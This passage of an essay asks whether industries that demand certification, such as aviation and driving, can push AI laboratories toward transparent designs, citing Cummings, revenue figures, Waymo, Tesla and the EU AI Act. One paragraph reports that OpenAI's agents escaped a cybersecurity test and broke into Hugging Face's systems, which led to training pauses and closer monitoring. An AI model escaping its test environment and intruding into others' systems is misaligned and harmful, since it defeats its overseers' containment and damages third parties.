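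Mary Cummings, an engineer who studies how people work with automation, argued for stricter treatment in *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (2021). She wrote that learned systems are brittle, meaning they fail when conditions change in ways that would hardly trouble a person. People can recognise a stop sign behind a branch because they know what to expect at a junction. She called this top-down reasoning and held that machine learning lacks it. She also described a reversing lorry that hit a driverless shuttle. The lorry's driver had assumed the shuttle would back up too, but it couldn't drive in reverse.

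Cummings also thought companies often mistake a good demonstration for a finished product. She argued that a car that works on sunny, well-marked streets in Arizona has worked in a relevant environment, but a realistic environment includes snow, low sun and faded lane markings. She wanted clear criteria and testing protocols so that regulators and buyers would know when a product worked in a realistic environment.

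Her diagnosis supports the aviation argument less than one might expect, because she did not think transparent methods would cure brittleness. In her view, hand-written symbols and learned networks both handle uncertainty badly, and combining them would not supply the missing judgement. If she is right, an industry could be justified in refusing opaque systems and still gain little from transparent ones.

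Some of her claims are out of date. Waymo now runs without a person in the car, which she said AI systems should not do in safety-critical settings. The company also uses a model trained with Gemini to interpret scenes such as a police officer directing traffic by hand. This is close to the top-down reasoning she found missing, and it came from a large, opaque model that Google had built for general purposes. Her warning about demonstrations still seems useful, since Tesla based its early claims on small samples.

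### Who pays for what

If industries that insist on certification are to steer AI research, they have to offer laboratories more money than opacity earns. Suppose a laboratory has yearly revenue R from general models, and a switch to transparent design would make those models weaker and lose it a fraction c of that revenue. Certified markets then have to bring in more than

c × R

to make the switch worthwhile, before the laboratory counts the cost of the research. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion in 2025. A loss of only 10% would be $2 billion a year. Garmin, whose Autoland system is one of the more advanced products in certified cockpits, sold less than $1 billion of aviation equipment in 2024, and nearly all of that paid for displays, radios and other conventional products. The sum gets harder to justify as the laboratories grow, because R rises while the number of cockpits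 hardly changes.

Medicine, cars and banking are much bigger markets than avionics. If they all refused opaque systems, c × R might look small by comparison. But carmakers and hospitals are already buying such systems, so the industries with the most money are not the ones refusing them.

Companies say they want explanations. In a 2024 McKinsey survey, 40% of respondents named explainability as a key risk of adopting generative AI, but only 17% said they were working to reduce that risk. The survey is two years old and the question was broad, but it suggests that many buyers who dislike opacity aren't willing to spend much to avoid it.

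Investors have backed opaque systems even in driving. Wayve raised $1 billion by pitching a single foundation model that would adapt to new cities, and in Understanding AI's view, optimism about Tesla's similar project has raised the company's share price.

Developers also lose less data from refusal than the argument assumes. Waymo says that no amount of simulation or supervised driving can replace miles without a driver. But where Tesla has no permit for driverless cars, it tests its Cybercab with a person at the wheel, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, an article that AutoGuide says it wrote with AI and then edited. Tesla still collects recordings this way, and a human takes responsibility. Developers of general models lose even less, because those models learn from text, code and millions of conversations that no aviation authority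 controls.

Companies in safety-critical industries have paid for some transparency research. Engineers at the driving company Motional and researchers at MIT developed CW-Net, which translates a learned planner's internal activity into concepts that people understand. Kenny and colleagues (2024) tested it on a real car and reported that it explained the planner's behaviour without making it drive worse. This supports the claim that industrial demand leads to investment in transparency, but the claim that such investment leads to AGI is much weaker. A concept such as "stopped behind another car" helps a safety driver, but it is unlikely to help anyone build a better general reasoner. Driving systems have borrowed more from general models such as Gemini than they have contributed to them.

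### Laws and accidents

A law could put opaque systems at a disadvantage in every industry at once, and the EU's AI Act comes closest to doing so. For high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring, it requires risk management, records, human oversight and enough transparency for the organisation using a system to interpret its output. In most of these cases developers may assess their own compliance, which is much milder than aircraft certification. The requirements were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Developers who expected the law to make readable systems profitable will have to wait. Even then, a company with good documentation and tests may be able to comply without changing how it builds its networks.

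Accidents have had a quicker effect. After OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI paused some of its training. Later incidents led to further pauses. These pauses delayed a leading laboratory's work on the models closest to AGI, which aviation's refusals have never done. But OpenAI has mainly responded by restricting what its models can reach and monitoring them more closely, which it could do without making the networks themselves readable.

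Such incidents are the most plausible way for outside demands to affect when AGI arrives. If laboratories could not contain opaque models well enough to keep training them, transparent design might become the faster route because training of opaque models would have stopped. Governments could have the same effect by forbidding large training runs without evidence about a model's internals. Neither has happened yet, and a pause of a few weeks is short compared with the delay of 1.7 years or more that a 100-fold computing penalty would cause.

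Rules about particular uses have much less effect on when AGI arrives. An airline can refuse an opaque AI copilot, but the laboratory can still sell the same model to programmers and spend the proceeds on a larger one. Aviation is also adopting AI too slowly to lead its development. Cote reports that EASA expects people and AI to work as teams until 2035, with advanced automation and autonomous flight only after that. If AGI arrives before then, the cockpit will be one of the last places to use it, and the engineers who certify it will have to work with whatever design the laboratories chose.
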